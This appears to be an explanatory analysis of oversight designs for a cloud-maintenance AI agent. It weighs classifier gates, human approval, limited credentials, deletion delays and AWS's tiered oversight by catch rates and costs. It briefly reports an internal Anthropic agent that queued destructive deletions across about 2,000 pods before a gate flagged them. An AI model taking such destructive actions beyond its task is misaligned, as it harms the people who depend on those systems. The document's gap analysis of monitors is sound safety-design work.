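Based on Anthropic's tests of the classifier's two stages, the booking company would block roughly 324 more harmless calls a day if it used only the fast, stricter first stage. It would also stop roughly 0.21 more dangerous calls a day, or one for every 1,560 additional false alarms.

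In the method, a decision counts as a "non-risk" only while its assumptions hold. The 48-hour delay is a non-risk if someone reads the log every day, but it becomes a risk if nobody reads it at weekends. Limited access has no emergency route, which is a risk until the company sets one up.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The catch rates came from a coding study with clearly dangerous commands, and they may not apply to cloud maintenance. This agent's work is closer to the ambiguous requests on which Claude Code's classifier missed 81% of unsafe actions. At that miss rate, 1.62 dangerous calls would run each day, almost as many as with full approval. We don't know how many unsafe actions people would miss on the same requests, so this doesn't show that the two designs are equal.

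False-alarm rates can change just as much. *Shall We Approve?* paired each of its 102 tasks containing a harmful tool with an identical-looking task in which the tool was harmless. A model given only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. The same model blocked 1.0% when it also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run. A company that wants to use a published rate therefore needs to check what information the gate had in the original test. The company could measure its own rates by planting harmless imitations of dangerous calls in the agent's work.

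Adding a second gate may also help less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Suppose a person reviews every call the classifier allows. If the person's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, 0.190 dangerous calls would run each day. But Anthropic's testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, 0.209 dangerous calls would run each day, compared with 0.220 for the classifier alone. The person would stop one additional dangerous call every 88 days, after nearly 1,500 hours of reviewing.

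Combining the classifier with limited access looks better, at 0.044 dangerous calls a day if the two controls fail independently. If the classifier's misses all fall among the calls that the credentials permit, the figure is 0.22, no better than the classifier alone. Some overlap is likely. For example, if an operator asks the agent to free storage and it empties the wrong folder, the credentials permit the deletion because clearing folders is part of the job, and the classifier may accept it because the operator asked for a cleanup. The delay would still help, since it works regardless of why the other controls failed.

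The calculation also counts every irreversible event as one, although some can do far more harm than others. An agent inside Anthropic once tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which the company runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The same gate could miss a similar command another time, and that would add one to the count, the same as losing an old log file.

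Assume that 99 of every 100 irreversible events cost $1,000 and the other one costs $1 million. The average is then about $11,000 per event, and 91% of it comes from the rare large loss. With the classifier's eight events a year, the company would have a two-in-three chance of going five years without a large loss, in which case its records would make the design look about ten times cheaper than it is. Halving the number of small losses would reduce the expected cost by less than 5%. The company would gain more by finding the few calls that could cost $1 million and making them impossible, for example by keeping backups in an account that the agent can't reach.

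### Amazon's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a mixture of the four designs. It sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility, and a gateway outside the agent enforces the resulting tiers. The examples and call counts below are assumptions for the booking company.

| Tier | AWS's criterion | Example | Calls per day |
|---|---|---|---|
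| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | Restart one server | 3,900 |
| Notify | Medium risk; the action runs and an operator learns of it | Change a configuration | 80 |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Delete a backup | 20 |

If staff spend 15 seconds on each notice and a minute on each approval, the tiers take 40 minutes a day. Suppose 80% of the dangerous calls fall into the approval tier. With only 20 prompts a day, staff might stop 17% of those calls, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session. The tiers would then stop 13.6% of all dangerous calls, the same share as full approval, in 4% of the staff time.

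It is still weak protection, letting 1.73 dangerous calls run each day. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of unsafe requests when the screen explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. If staff did the same, 0.79 dangerous calls would run each day, still more than with the classifier. The guidance does recommend including an impact assessment and the agent's history in each request, running an automated filter before the human review, having a fallback when nobody answers, and recording who decided and why.

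This is a vendor's advice, and two of its five implementation steps call for Amazon products. The guidance gives no catch rates or other measurements to support the tiers. It cites Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, as a good example because users can choose between reviewing each action and full autonomy. Kiro is also the agent in the disputed outage of December 2025. According to The Decoder, a senior employee called that outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon attributes the December outage to misconfigured access controls. If that is correct, narrower permissions would have prevented it whether Kiro was running autonomously or a user was reviewing each action.

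AWS's *Appendix A* rates the risk of neglecting each of its recommendations. It rates that risk as high for minimum permissions and tiered oversight, but only medium for managing reviewers' cognitive load. That seems too low for a company that relies on the approval tier, because the tier gives little protection if reviewers can't recognise a dangerous request.

Reversibility is important in both the tiers and the calculation. AWS uses it mainly to decide which actions need approval, but a designer can often change how reversible an action is. Deleting a storage volume belongs in the approval tier if the deletion is immediate. With a 48-hour delay, the company could move it to the notification tier, because an operator would have time to object and the agent wouldn't have to wake anyone at 3 a.m.
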